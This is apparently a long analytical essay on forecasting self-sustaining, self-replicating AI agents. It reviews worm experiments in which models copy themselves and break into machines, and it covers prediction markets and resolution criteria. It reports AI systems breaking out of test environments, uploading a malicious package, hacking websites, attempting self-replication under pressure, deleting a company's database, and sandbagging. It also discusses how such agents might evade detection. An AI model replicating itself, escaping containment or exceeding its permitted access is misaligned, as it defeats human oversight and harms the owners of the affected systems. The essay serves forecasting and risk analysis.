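The best-known part of the study is the worm test on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in most trials and was the only open-weight model tested to complete the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out, as the study itself acknowledges, that GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. The models that might have fit on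 those devices could not complete the cycle.

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They roughly project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, and that small weight-carrying replicators "may be possible soon after". They expect the population to double in a matter of days, which is consistent with the three-day example above.

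The end of 2026 is less than four weeks away, so anyone who repeats the test with the latest small models will soon be able to check the projection. But matching GLM-5.2 would show only that a small model can copy itself between devices that require no login. For that reason, Zhou and Freeman describe their results as an upper bound on real-world success. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

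Saxton's own small test shows how little a single cheap device can run. The board that runs the lights in Saxton's house has 4 gigabytes of memory. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters ran on it at a comfortable 13 tokens per second and passed six of eight checks. In one failure, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A version four times the size would probably have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes and only 3 were free. Six prompts on one evening are weak evidence, but they illustrate why Zhou and Freeman had to spread a larger model over so many boxes.

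### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer complained that the Anthropic experiment was designed to succeed and wrote that it showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

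Kurtzer has a strong case on self-replication, because the model in charge stayed on its own server. The experiment also involved little hacking, though the other studies partly fill that gap. The Palisade and Toronto agents did break in, and Qwen3.6-27B also copied its own weights. But those agents had GPUs to run on. None of these studies has shown a small model breaking into cheap devices, installing itself there and using those devices to repeat the process.

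The complaint about agency matters less, because an agent that copies itself on its owner's orders can still be self-sustaining. There is also some evidence that models try to copy themselves without such orders. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of computers.

In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Computer worms are an old problem, which is a good argument against alarm but does little to lower the forecast, because an agent doesn't have to pose a new kind of danger to count. If anything, the history of worms suggests that many machines will always be badly protected, though it also suggests that defenders will have tools and habits that work against agents too.

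### What laboratory success leaves untested

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the network experiments seems to have included a person trying to remove the agent while it ran. The experiments therefore give some idea of $b$, the rate at which an agent can make copies, but almost none of $r$, the rate at which others would remove them. A forecaster needs both rates to predict whether the population will grow.

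The researchers also supplied the machines, the electricity and access to any commercial models the agents used. No published experiment seems to have required a single agent to earn money, buy a server, copy itself there and keep earning from both machines. The Lisbon agent did roughly this, and it requires no hacking.

Outside researchers may have to run such tests themselves. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. Either company might still test for it, but a worrying result would have fewer automatic consequences.

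Finally, the experiments were short. The fifteen Toronto runs were the longest of the network tests, at seven days each, or 105 days in total. Even if the worm had survived every run and the laboratory had perfectly modeled the real internet, the daily chance of dying out could still be as high as 3 in 105, or about 2.9%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, an agent would have roughly a one-in-200 chance of lasting six months.

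## Confirmation: what evidence would settle the question

For a question about a self-sustaining agent to resolve YES, someone has to notice the agent before the deadline (detection), establish that it is an AI covering its own costs and not a person or ordinary malware (attribution), and publish the evidence (publication). The question could still resolve NO if an agent supported itself for six months but nobody reported it in time.

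### From an event to a YES

An agent that appears early leaves more time for these steps, so a forecaster should treat each possible date separately. For a deadline $T$,

$$P(\text{YES}) = \sum_{t \le T} P(\text{event at } t) \times P(\text{detected, attributed and published by } T \mid \text{event at } t)$$

Suppose a question requires both the event and the report before 2030, and a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely by then.

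| Year of event | Chance of event | Chance of confirmation before 2030 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 25% | 22% | 5.5% |
| Total | 50% | 40% on average | 20% |

Half the chance of the event falls in 2029, when models are most capable, but that year adds the least to the forecast because little time remains to confirm it. If reports counted until the end of 2030, the three confirmation chances might rise to 80%, 70% and 50%. The forecast would then be 31%, although the event would be no more likely.

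The confirmation column should also include the chance that someone confirms a later agent after the first goes unnoticed. If five agents each had an independent 15% chance of being confirmed, the chance that at least one would be confirmed is 56%. The first confirmed agent may therefore not be the first that existed.

A NO is also weak evidence that the event didn't happen. With the figures in the table, a forecaster who started at 50% should still put the chance that it happened at 37.5% after a NO.

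An incident can go undetected for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breakout. It went through 141,006 test runs, found all three incidents by the next day and published on 30 July. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A question with a deadline of 30 June would have resolved NO, even though the evidence was already in Anthropic's files.

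In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, which removed it automatically after about an hour. The removal did not reveal that an AI had written and uploaded the package. Hosting companies might likewise close a self-sustaining agent's account for suspicious traffic without learning that the customer was an AI.

Outsiders can sometimes find and confirm an incident themselves. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) covers a May break-in attempt that became public in late September. The research group Transluce had found several attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including one on the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Australia's government then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government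 information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*).

The delay for a self-sustaining agent would probably be longer than three or four months, because in all these cases a large company had launched the agents and could check its own records. The Lisbon agent's programmer has stopped checking on it, and its records are split among a server company, a model company and a cryptocurrency wallet.

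### Whose word counts

Forecasting questions use very different standards of proof, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

The Metaculus question on fifty devices uses "credible sources" as its standard, but well-informed people can repeat a mistake. On 1 February 2026, Clark, who works at Anthropic and would pass most tests of credibility, wrote in *Import AI 443* that the conversation on Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents, was "driven by AI agents, rather than people". Within about a week, investigators had shown that people could post there as agents and that at least one famous post was fake. To guard against such mistakes, a question could require that the source has examined the agent's records, and set a sixty-day wait between the first report and a YES.

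Pfau's standard requires evidence that convinces the question's author, so traders have to forecast the author's judgment as well as the event. An author who has long expected such agents may accept weak evidence, while a sceptical one may keep asking for more. The standard does at least make one person responsible for reading the evidence, which a standard that relies on "credible sources" may not.

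A company's own statement is usually reliable on dates and numbers, because the company has the logs, but less reliable on what the facts mean. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it later had to revise its account of the models' reasoning. With self-sustaining agents, companies would more often miss an event than misinterpret one, because no developer can see what an open-weight model does on a rented server.

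Mizrahi's standard of "overwhelming evidence" rarely produces a false YES, but an agent with two servers and a modest income would probably never meet it.

The question *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic* concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It can resolve YES on a public report from one of five named AI companies or four named testing bodies, or on "credible private confirmation" from one of them. Private confirmation would cover an event that a company preferred not to publish, but forecasters could not check the ruling, and a mistaken YES might never be discovered. Employees of the named companies would also know the answer before anyone else.

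The last standard is the verdict of a named commentator. The play-money market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* copied a prediction for 2025 from a Forbes column. Its creator promised to follow the columnist's verdict "even if I or others disagree". One trader offered to bet the price down to 20% if the market had stricter criteria and did not depend on that verdict. The price was 48% at one point and 40% later, so for this trader the choice of resolver made a difference of at least 20 points.

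The columnist Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong" in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to hack into organisations largely autonomously, but Toews did not count this because people had chosen the goals. By that reasoning, the Lisbon agent would not count either, because its programmer told it to stay online. A commentator's verdict is quick and final, but it uses a definition that the question's author did not write. Toews also wrote that no true incident had happened "or at least was publicly reported", which leaves open whether one occurred.

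A better arrangement would be a small panel, named in advance, with access to records and no stake in the outcome. It should accept evidence from anyone, including hosting companies, police forces and the agent's owner, and explain its ruling publicly. This would cost more than a rule that refers to credible sources, and few platforms would pay for it on an ordinary question.

### The records a resolver would need

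A resolver would need proof that a model makes the agent's decisions, that no human is steering it, that it covers its costs, and that it is still running.

The best evidence that a model makes the decisions is a complete log of the model's inputs, its outputs and what the agent did next. A log from the owner alone proves little, because a person could have written the model's outputs by hand. If a large company hosts the model, it can compare the log with its own. If the agent runs an open-weight model, investigators can feed the recorded inputs to the same weights and see whether they get similar outputs.

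It is harder to show that nobody is directing the agent. A programmer could email it instructions while posing as a customer, and login records would not show this, so the resolver would also need the agent's incoming messages.

Financial records also need careful checking. Payments in many cryptocurrencies are public, so anyone can add up what a wallet received and spent. But the public record lists addresses without names, so an owner can easily use a second wallet to pose as a customer. Invoices, delivered work and a few customers willing to talk would be stronger evidence than the wallet's transactions alone.

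To show that the agent is still running, an investigator could send it a new question and ask for an answer signed with the wallet's secret key. The signature would show that whoever answered holds the key, but that might be the agent or its owner. The investigator could learn more by repeating the test at random hours for several weeks, or by offering the agent a small paid job and watching the work appear on its server.

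### People posing as agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum meant only for AI agents. Some of its agents seemed to found a religion and call for the end of humanity. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. The site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz could take over any agent's account and rewrite its posts.

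The clearest case of a human posing as a bot was a post calling for private spaces where humans could not watch the bots. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared it widely before MIT Technology Review found that a person had written it, according to Business Today (2026).

In Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, there is an attempt to tell the two apart by timing. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average length:

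$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

A value below 0.5 counted as autonomous and a value above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, which left about 30% unclassified. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li inferred that human-operated accounts came back first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the following days to scheduled agents that needed no new login and returned before the humans did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict, so the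 shutdown supports the method less firmly than Li suggests.

Timing would be a poor test for a self-sustaining agent. If the Lisbon agent posts whenever a job comes in, and jobs arrive at random, its coefficient of variation will be about 1, on the border of "human-influenced". A person posting on a simple timer would score close to zero. Li also found four accounts that produced about 32% of all comments, often within seconds of one another on the same post. That pattern shows automation, but a script with no AI could produce it.

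People will have good reasons to fake the first self-sustaining agent. A story about one can bring in donations and attention, and a meme coin linked to Moltbook rose 1,800%. If fakes are common, they could fool even a careful resolver. Suppose twenty people each present an agent, only one agent is real, and the resolver accepts a real agent 90% of the time and a fake 5% of the time. On average, the resolver will accept 0.9 real agents and 0.95 fakes, so an accepted claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. This is a strong reason to require records from companies that have no stake in the claim.

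### Staying hidden and being found

In August 2026, a commenter in an online discussion of self-replicating agents estimated a 30% chance that one already supported itself and that nobody could eradicate it. The commenter reasoned that agents can easily support and copy themselves and are hard to remove, but expected any such agent to be fairly small.

Another commenter argued that people try harder to remove an agent the more it affects their lives, especially if those people are powerful. They might ignore an agent that writes blog posts or runs small cryptocurrency scams, but they would hunt seriously for one that caused visible trouble, and at present capabilities they would probably succeed. The commenter made an exception for a model that had escaped from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the developer would want to find it to protect the company's reputation even if the model did no harm.

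The second argument makes a hidden agent more plausible, but 30% still seems high. The agents with published accounts have mostly lost money, so supporting oneself does not look easy, at least by honest work. The absence of any confirmed case should also lower the estimate. If such an agent had a 40% chance of being confirmed by August, someone who now estimates 30% must have started at about 42% before considering that absence. With a 90% chance of confirmation, they must have started at 81%. So the estimate is reasonable only for someone who thinks these agents are very hard to detect, or who already thought it very likely that one existed.

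Nolan reports that safety experts similarly worry that copies running in places unknown to their creators would be hard to trace or shut off. Even if such an agent existed, a forecasting question would stay at NO as long as nobody could find it.

A simple model shows how strongly the survival and confirmation requirements conflict. Suppose a question requires an agent to survive for 180 days and allows another year for confirmation. Suppose also that defenders remove an agent as soon as anyone notices it, and that whoever notices it publishes proof.

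| Chance that someone notices it each day | Survives 180 days | Someone then notices within a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 330 | 58% | 67% | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 3% | Over 99% | 2.6% |

No daily chance of discovery gives a result above 39%, because a very quiet agent survives but stays unknown, while a conspicuous one is discovered before it qualifies. These assumptions are pessimistic, since some agents might survive discovery, and many agents running at once would give investigators more chances. Even so, the first confirmed agent will probably have caused enough trouble to prompt an investigation, but too little to prompt one quickly.

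If a question requires the agent to still be running when the resolver rules, a security firm that finds it has to choose between leaving it online, where it may keep harming its victims, and shutting it down, which destroys the evidence for a YES. The criteria should instead accept records showing that the agent was active on dates at least six months apart, even if the firm shut it down on the day of discovery.

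Confirmation could also come from an owner who sets up an agent as an experiment, keeps every log and asks an outside auditor to watch from the first day. Nobody would have to discover such an agent by chance, and it could be harmless. The auditor would need to verify that the owner had stopped helping, which is difficult when the owner wants the question to resolve YES.

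## What current forecasts say

No forecasting platform seems to have published a probability that an AI agent will earn enough to cover its costs and keep running for a set period. The existing forecasts are for related events, and most of them come from fewer than twenty people.

### Fifty devices: 82%, then 78%

The Manifold question about an AI copying itself onto 50 devices before 2030 has the longest record. In January 2025 the probability was 82%, and 17 people had traded. By April one more person had traded, the total traded had risen from 2,410 to 2,415 units of play money, and the probability was still 82%. The latest figure, 78% in May 2026, comes from a list of related markets beside Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself*, a question about web applications.

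The drop does not show that traders had become more doubtful, because by then they had less time left. If an event has a constant rate $h$ per year, its chance of happening in the next $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

An 82% chance over five years implies a rate of 0.34 a year, or about a 29% chance in any one year. After sixteen months without the event, the same rate would have given a 72% chance over the remaining 44 months. A price of 78% implies a higher rate of 0.41 a year, or about a 34% chance in any one year. If traders kept to that rate and saw no qualifying event, the price on 5 December 2026 should be about 72%.

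In a market this small, one person's bet could account for the difference between 29% and 34% a year. There is also an old argument for a lower probability. In the comments on Pfau's Manifold market, *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware*, a trader who expected a late date wrote that a virus containing a neural network costs much more than an ordinary one and earns its maker no more. That was a good argument when models were expensive and could not hack, but it is weaker now that an AI worm can look for flaws its maker never knew about.

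### Escape, harm and income

Forecasts on two questions about escape were both 7% when last reported. The first, from 14 Metaculus forecasters in September 2026, was the chance of confirmation before 2027 that the July "swarm" took OpenAI model weights. The second, from 15 traders in June in a market that Claudius Maximus created, was the chance that the trading agent Terminator2 would leave its cloud server before 2027. The match is a coincidence, since the first forecast depends on what investigators find out about a past event and the second on what a single agent does next.

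Probabilities are much higher in markets on harm. In July 2025, a Manifold market on a public "rogue AI" incident by 2029 stood at 89%, with 44 traders. The figure is high partly because the market's criteria call for a liberal reading of "attempts" to cause harm. A language model that started advising people not to install security updates on their phones would count, even with no plan behind the advice.

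Traders give lower probabilities on narrower questions about harm. In July 2025, nine traders on Manifold gave a 60% chance that an AI would scam somebody out of at least $500 before 2030 without explicit instructions to do so. In April 2026, seven traders gave a 21% chance of a yes on Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*. That question requires the company to be worth over $10 billion and its own staff to have started the agent for a harmless purpose.

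Traders give the scam a 60% chance over four and a half years, while the forecast for the corporate accident is 21% over the last eight and a half months of 2026. The formula above converts these to about 18% and 28% a year, so the scam's forecast is higher only because it covers a longer period.

By July 2025, 14 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which concerns systems outside an AI's designated environment. Their median forecast was 10 July 2028, with a 25% chance of a date before 30 January 2027 and a 25% chance of one after 15 May 2030.

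Very few forecasts cover income. In May 2026, Manifold's list of related markets showed a 17% chance that by January 2027 AI would independently run three successful companies of a kind that used to need programmers. That now looks too high, given the losses at all fifteen of Andon Labs' businesses this week. Interrobang's market on economically self-sufficient agents has no single headline percentage.

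### How little a thin market shows

The Metaculus question on the first model capable of self-replication had only two forecasters. Its quartiles were December 2025 and October 2027, but that range may be little more than two people's guesses combined. By comparison, about 1,700 people have answered the Metaculus question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. More bettors make a market more accurate, both in theory and in practice, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026).

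Some rough arithmetic shows what numbers can do. Suppose each forecaster's error is typically 20 percentage points and independent of everyone else's. The error of the average is then

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or 14 points for two people, 5 for fifteen, and half a point for 1,700.

Forecasters' errors are not independent, and adding more forecasters does not correct a mistake they share. The 50-device market belongs to a series called "AI Warning Signs", which probably attracts people who already worry about AI. Adding more people like them would make the estimate more stable but equally biased.

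Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, and nobody can check it for a single question that closes in 2030. Some questions are also vaguely worded. Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures and relies on such markets, has called Manifold's questions "sometimes somewhat subjective". When the price moves on a subjective question, traders may have changed their minds about how its creator will resolve it, not about AI.

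### Dates from individuals

Amodei made the oldest of the dated predictions in 2024, when he said models might be able to survive in the wild sometime from 2025 to 2028. It will be too early to call this wrong until 2029. Someone who accepts the 2026 laboratory results as sufficient evidence could already consider the prediction correct, though none of those experiments tested whether an agent could survive people trying to remove it.

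In early 2026, participants in an online discussion made predictions about scaffold-only replicators built on OpenClaw. One gave even odds of seeing them by the end of the year. The writer who had raised the subject put the chance that they would cause serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. A third participant expected the danger to grow in six to nine months, once open-weight models caught up with the commercial models of the day. A fourth said they had wrongly expected such agents to spiral out of control within weeks or months, and that the agents had not been autonomous enough.

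Spreading the 50% chance evenly over March to December leaves a chance of about 6% for the last 26 days of the year, assuming that people would have noticed an earlier case.

In August 2026, a commenter predicted that by the end of the year there would be a self-replicating agent on the internet that nobody could eradicate "despite our best efforts". The same commenter expected it to have almost no effect on daily life. Someone replied with a date of July 2027 instead and suggested weakening "best efforts" to the reasonable effort people usually make. The weaker wording fits the rest of the prediction better, because people are unlikely to make their best effort to eradicate an agent that bothers nobody.

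The two commenters also expected different kinds of agents. The first expected a scaffold-only replicator that steals customers' API keys for hosted models. The second expected a worm that takes over idle graphics processors, such as those that universities buy but forget to monitor.

Others in the discussion doubted both. One argued that human criminals with better models and larger machines would find those processors first and leave nothing for an AI. This sceptic also thought that companies selling access to models would demand identification as soon as crime increased. The first commenter replied that sellers outside the United States will take cryptocurrency without asking for identification. As support, the commenter counted 1,024 offers on a site where people rent out processors, of which 585 came from outside the US, across two dozen countries and territories. The sceptic answered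 that most of those places trade with rich countries and would give in to pressure.

Evidence could settle this disagreement, which makes it a better one than most in the field. For example, if anonymous computing power is still cheap after the first serious wave of AI-run crime, the earlier forecast dates become more plausible.

### A hundred thousand rogue agents by November

The most detailed dated forecast is a scenario by Ånestrand (2025), *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*. It changes the plot of AI 2027, a widely read story about how AI might develop, from mid-2026 onward. It defines a "rogue AI" as a self-replicating system that operates without human oversight. Ånestrand separately forecast when a model could do this, when the first wave of rogue AIs would start, and how many there would be.

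In one forecast, a company develops a model in early 2026 that can copy itself across cloud servers without human control. The first wave of self-sustaining agents follows about six months later, after somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some owners let agents loose by taking too few precautions, while others send them out on purpose, usually with some cryptocurrency to start with and an instruction to earn more.

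The number of agents then grows exponentially to about 100,000 in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. If the wave began with 100 agents on 1 July, their number would have to double every twelve days to reach 100,000 by 1 November, then about every five weeks to pass a million by 1 March. Ånestrand expects this slowdown because the agents run short of machines, and puts the ceiling at a few million in a comment on the scenario. This reasoning applies best to weight-carrying replicators, which need a powerful computer for each running model. Scaffold-only replicators would run out of money and accounts first.

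Ånestrand also divided the November population by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

Most of the first group resemble the Lisbon agent. Their owners told them to earn money, and many pass some of it back. Ånestrand still calls them rogue because nobody can control them anymore. The cyberwarfare agents start with state money and only partly replace it, so most would fail a funding test. That leaves up to 80,000 agents that might count as self-sustaining.

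As of 5 December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining AI agent in the wild. On 31 October, Bonifacic still described self-replicating AI as a future development that Anthropic had warned was close.

The scenario's count of 100,000 such agents was wrong by a very wide margin. A few could exist without anyone knowing, but if there were 100,000, and each had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure by now, about a hundred cases would have come to light. The scenario also describes governments assembling teams to hunt the agents and a brief public panic over whether the agents can improve themselves.

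The scenario's earlier steps were much more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could usually break into a test machine and install a working model there, and by the summer open-weight models were spreading across laboratory networks. People also gave agents wallets and told them to pay for themselves, as the developer in Poland did in August. The scenario was wrong about the next step, in which agents would earn enough to buy more servers, because they could not pay for even one.

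It is fair to score the scenario's number of agents as a prediction because Ånestrand backed it with a separate forecast. It would be unfair to score every line that way, since a story with that many steps is almost certain to get something wrong.

### Ten scores that add up to 60

The website Rogue AI Agent Tracker leads with a single score, while the other forecasts give dates or odds. On 13 June 2026 the score was 60%, and the site predicted that "Self-sustaining Autonomous" would be reached in 37 to 98 days, with a best guess of 16 August. The 60% is the sum of scores for ten capabilities, each scored out of ten based on the strongest news item or study about it.

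| Capability | Score | Leading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the task | 7 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups |
| Using powerful access unsupervised | 7 | The same deletion |
| Carrying out long tasks | 7 | The Toronto worm |
| Obtaining resources | 7 | An agent ordered far too many Amazon servers for a network scan |
| Replicating or migrating | 7 | The Toronto worm |
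| Persisting | 6 | The Toronto worm |
| Delegating to others | 5 | Andon Labs' café agent hired staff |
| Passing on what it learned | 5 | A tax program that OpenAI and Thrive improve in a loop |
| Trading with other agents | 5 | An attacker emptied wallets linked to an agent |
| Funding itself | 4 | AI-run radio stations looked for sponsors |

No existing agent has a score of 60. That total combines the best results from seven unrelated systems, including a worm that never earned anything and a café that did not copy itself.

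Because the index is a sum, high scores can also offset low ones. The headline date is when the index is expected to reach 75. If the five sevens all became tens, the index would reach exactly 75 with self-funding still at 4, so it would meet the website's threshold for self-sustaining autonomy even though agents could not cover their own costs. If every score except self-funding were ten, the index would be 94. A self-sustaining agent needs funding, persistence and autonomy together, so the lowest of those three scores is more informative than the total.

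Some of the other capabilities are unnecessary. The Lisbon agent would lose up to twenty points because it has never gone beyond its task or traded with another agent.

Even the score of 4 is generous. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending May 22* (2026) attributes the rise to one of Andon Labs' radio stations, which had negotiated sponsorship money for its own programme. It counts this revenue but doesn't give the station's running costs. The category also includes agents that "reliably attempted" to cover their own costs, so most of the loss-making agents of 2026 would qualify.

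The percent sign invites people to read the index as a 60% chance of something. Suppose the scores really were probabilities, so that 7 meant a 70% chance that agents had the capability, and suppose they were independent. The chance of having all ten would be

$$0.7^5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5^3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.5\%$$

That figure is no better as a forecast, since nobody meant the scores as probabilities and the capabilities are surely correlated to some extent. It does show how much a sum of scores can differ from the probability of having all the capabilities at once.

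To get its dates, the tracker runs 2,000 simulations in which the index jumps as often, and by as much, as it did over the previous sixty days. The whole projection rests on roughly eight jumps in that period, or about 0.13 a day. The median dates all fit a straight line that rises by 0.23 points a day. The method assumes that the last forty points will come at the same rate as recent ones, although the last six points for self-funding would require an agent to do something none has publicly done. Because each score permanently keeps its best item, the index can never fall. Every simulation eventually reaches 100, so the method cannot produce a forecast of "never".

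The forecast dates in Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026) changed a great deal between 5 June (first column below) and 13 June (second column).

| Index level | Median date on 5 June | Median date on 13 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 27 September 2026 | 16 August 2026 | 42 days earlier |
| 90 | 27 December 2026 | 18 October 2026 | 70 days earlier |
| 100 | 25 February 2027 | 1 December 2026 | 86 days earlier |

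The Toronto worm, tested in a laboratory experiment in which no agent earned money, moved the projected date for reaching the top of the scale almost three months earlier. It raised the scores for replication and persistence, which affected the projection twice, by lifting the index and by making recent progress look faster. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 12* (2026), a post that GPT 5.5 wrote automatically, is more cautious than the projection below it. It notes that the worm stayed in a contained network, had no independent funding, and never faced a real clean-up.

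Both forecast windows for the index to reach 75 have closed, the later one on 20 November, and the median forecast date for it to reach 100 passed four days ago. Regardless of the index's value by then, there is no public evidence that the headline forecast of a self-sustaining agent came true.

### The same forecasts, sorted by event

| Event | Forecast | Made in | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
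| **Capability** | | | |
| Model able to replicate and survive | 2025 to 2028 | 2024 | Amodei |
| First model capable of self-replication | Median November 2026 | February 2025 | 2 on Metaculus |
| Model able to copy itself across the cloud | Early 2026 | 2025 | Ånestrand |
| **Spread** | | | |
| 50 devices before 2030 | 78% | May 2026 | 18 in April 2025, on Manifold |
| Scaffold-only replicators in 2026 | 50% | Early 2026 | One commenter |
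| Replicator that nobody can eradicate | End of 2026; July 2027 | August 2026 | Two commenters |
| 100,000 rogue agents | November 2026 | 2025 | Ånestrand |
| **Escape** | | | |
| Confirmation that the July swarm took weights | 7% before 2027 | September 2026 | 14 on Metaculus |
| Terminator2 leaves its server | 7% before 2027 | June 2026 | 15 on Manifold |
| **Intrusion and harm** | | | |
| Access to systems outside the AI's environment | Median July 2028 | July 2025 | 14 on Metaculus |
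| Public "rogue AI" incident | 89% by 2029 | July 2025 | 44 on Manifold |
| Uninstructed scam of $500 or more | 60% before 2030 | July 2025 | 9 on Manifold |
| Serious damage to a major company | 21% in 2026 | April 2026 | 7 on Manifold |
| **Income** | | | |
| AI runs three successful companies | 17% by January 2027 | May 2026 | Not shown, on Manifold |
| Economically self-sufficient agent | No single figure | June 2026 | 7, in the market by Interrobang |

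The forecasts in the table range from 7% to 89%, but few of them describe the same event, so one person could consistently accept almost every number. That person would believe that AI will very probably do some public harm by 2029, will probably spread to fifty machines before 2030, and probably did not take OpenAI's weights in July.

Forecasts of the same event are fairly close. The three capability forecasts overlap, and the two dates for an agent that nobody can eradicate are seven months apart. Zhou and Freeman's projected date for small models, which is this month, is also consistent with these forecasts.

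Forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly AI agents will spread once they are capable of it. If Ånestrand's scenario had come true, the 50-device question would almost certainly have resolved YES before the end of 2026. The market price in May implied only about a 24% chance of that in the rest of the year. Rewording the question could not reconcile these views, because one side expected capable agents to multiply within months and the other thought they might take years or need outside help.

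Differences in funding rules don't explain this spread, because almost none of the forecasters had to consider funding. Anyone who treats the 50-device market's 78% as a forecast for self-sustaining agents is assuming, probably without noticing, that funding won't be an obstacle.

### Have forecasters expected too little?

If forecasters generally expect too little of AI, the dates in the table should all move closer. Their record on incidents is mixed, though.

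Forecasters expected break-ins later than they happened. The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, almost exactly two years before the Metaculus median for unauthorised access and more than six months before the lower quartile, though only 14 people had answered. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, told Axios (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026) that events were also running ahead of that scenario's schedule, and that it had "undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early". Larsen had helped write a report on agents that used public websites to communicate. Volunteers looked for more such sites and found ten that nobody had disclosed, although Axios noted that much of what they found was small and unconfirmed.

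Forecasts on other incident questions erred in the opposite direction. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance of a major cyberattack, and the question resolved NO. The Forbes columnist's prediction for 2025 also failed. The hundred thousand agents that Ånestrand predicted did not appear, and OpenClaw agents did not run out of control within the few weeks that one commenter expected.

A single question that resolves NO is weak evidence of bias, especially when the forecast was 35%. But the later event, a self-sustaining agent, requires more than the earlier break-in. A break-in requires a capable model and a badly contained test. The developer funds both and has the logs when the break-in comes to light. A self-sustaining agent also needs customers or victims who will keep it supplied for months, and then someone outside has to find it. Better models make it easier for an agent to stay supplied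 but may make it harder to find.

Faster progress in models therefore shortens only one part of the forecast. Suppose someone expected models to be good enough by mid-2028, then allowed two years for an agent to find paying work and one more for confirmation. Their forecast would be mid-2031. If models turn out to be good enough now, that date moves up eighteen months, to the end of 2029. The other three years stay the same unless better models also shorten the search for paying work, and there is little sign of that so far in the results from Stockholm, San Francisco and Poland.

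## Where resolution disputes are likely

Polymarket has had expensive disputes over events far simpler than a self-sustaining agent. In 2025 its users bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. Zelenskyy then wore an outfit to a NATO summit that the New York Post called a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* pointed out that an official Polymarket account also called it a suit. On Polymarket, a user proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and anyone can challenge it by putting up a deposit too. The first outcome was YES, but after nine days of challenges it became NO, which matched a ruling in May on a similar outfit.

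The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put total trading at $242 million, with more than 57% of it (about $138 million) in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then everybody had seen the clothes, and only the ruling was in doubt.

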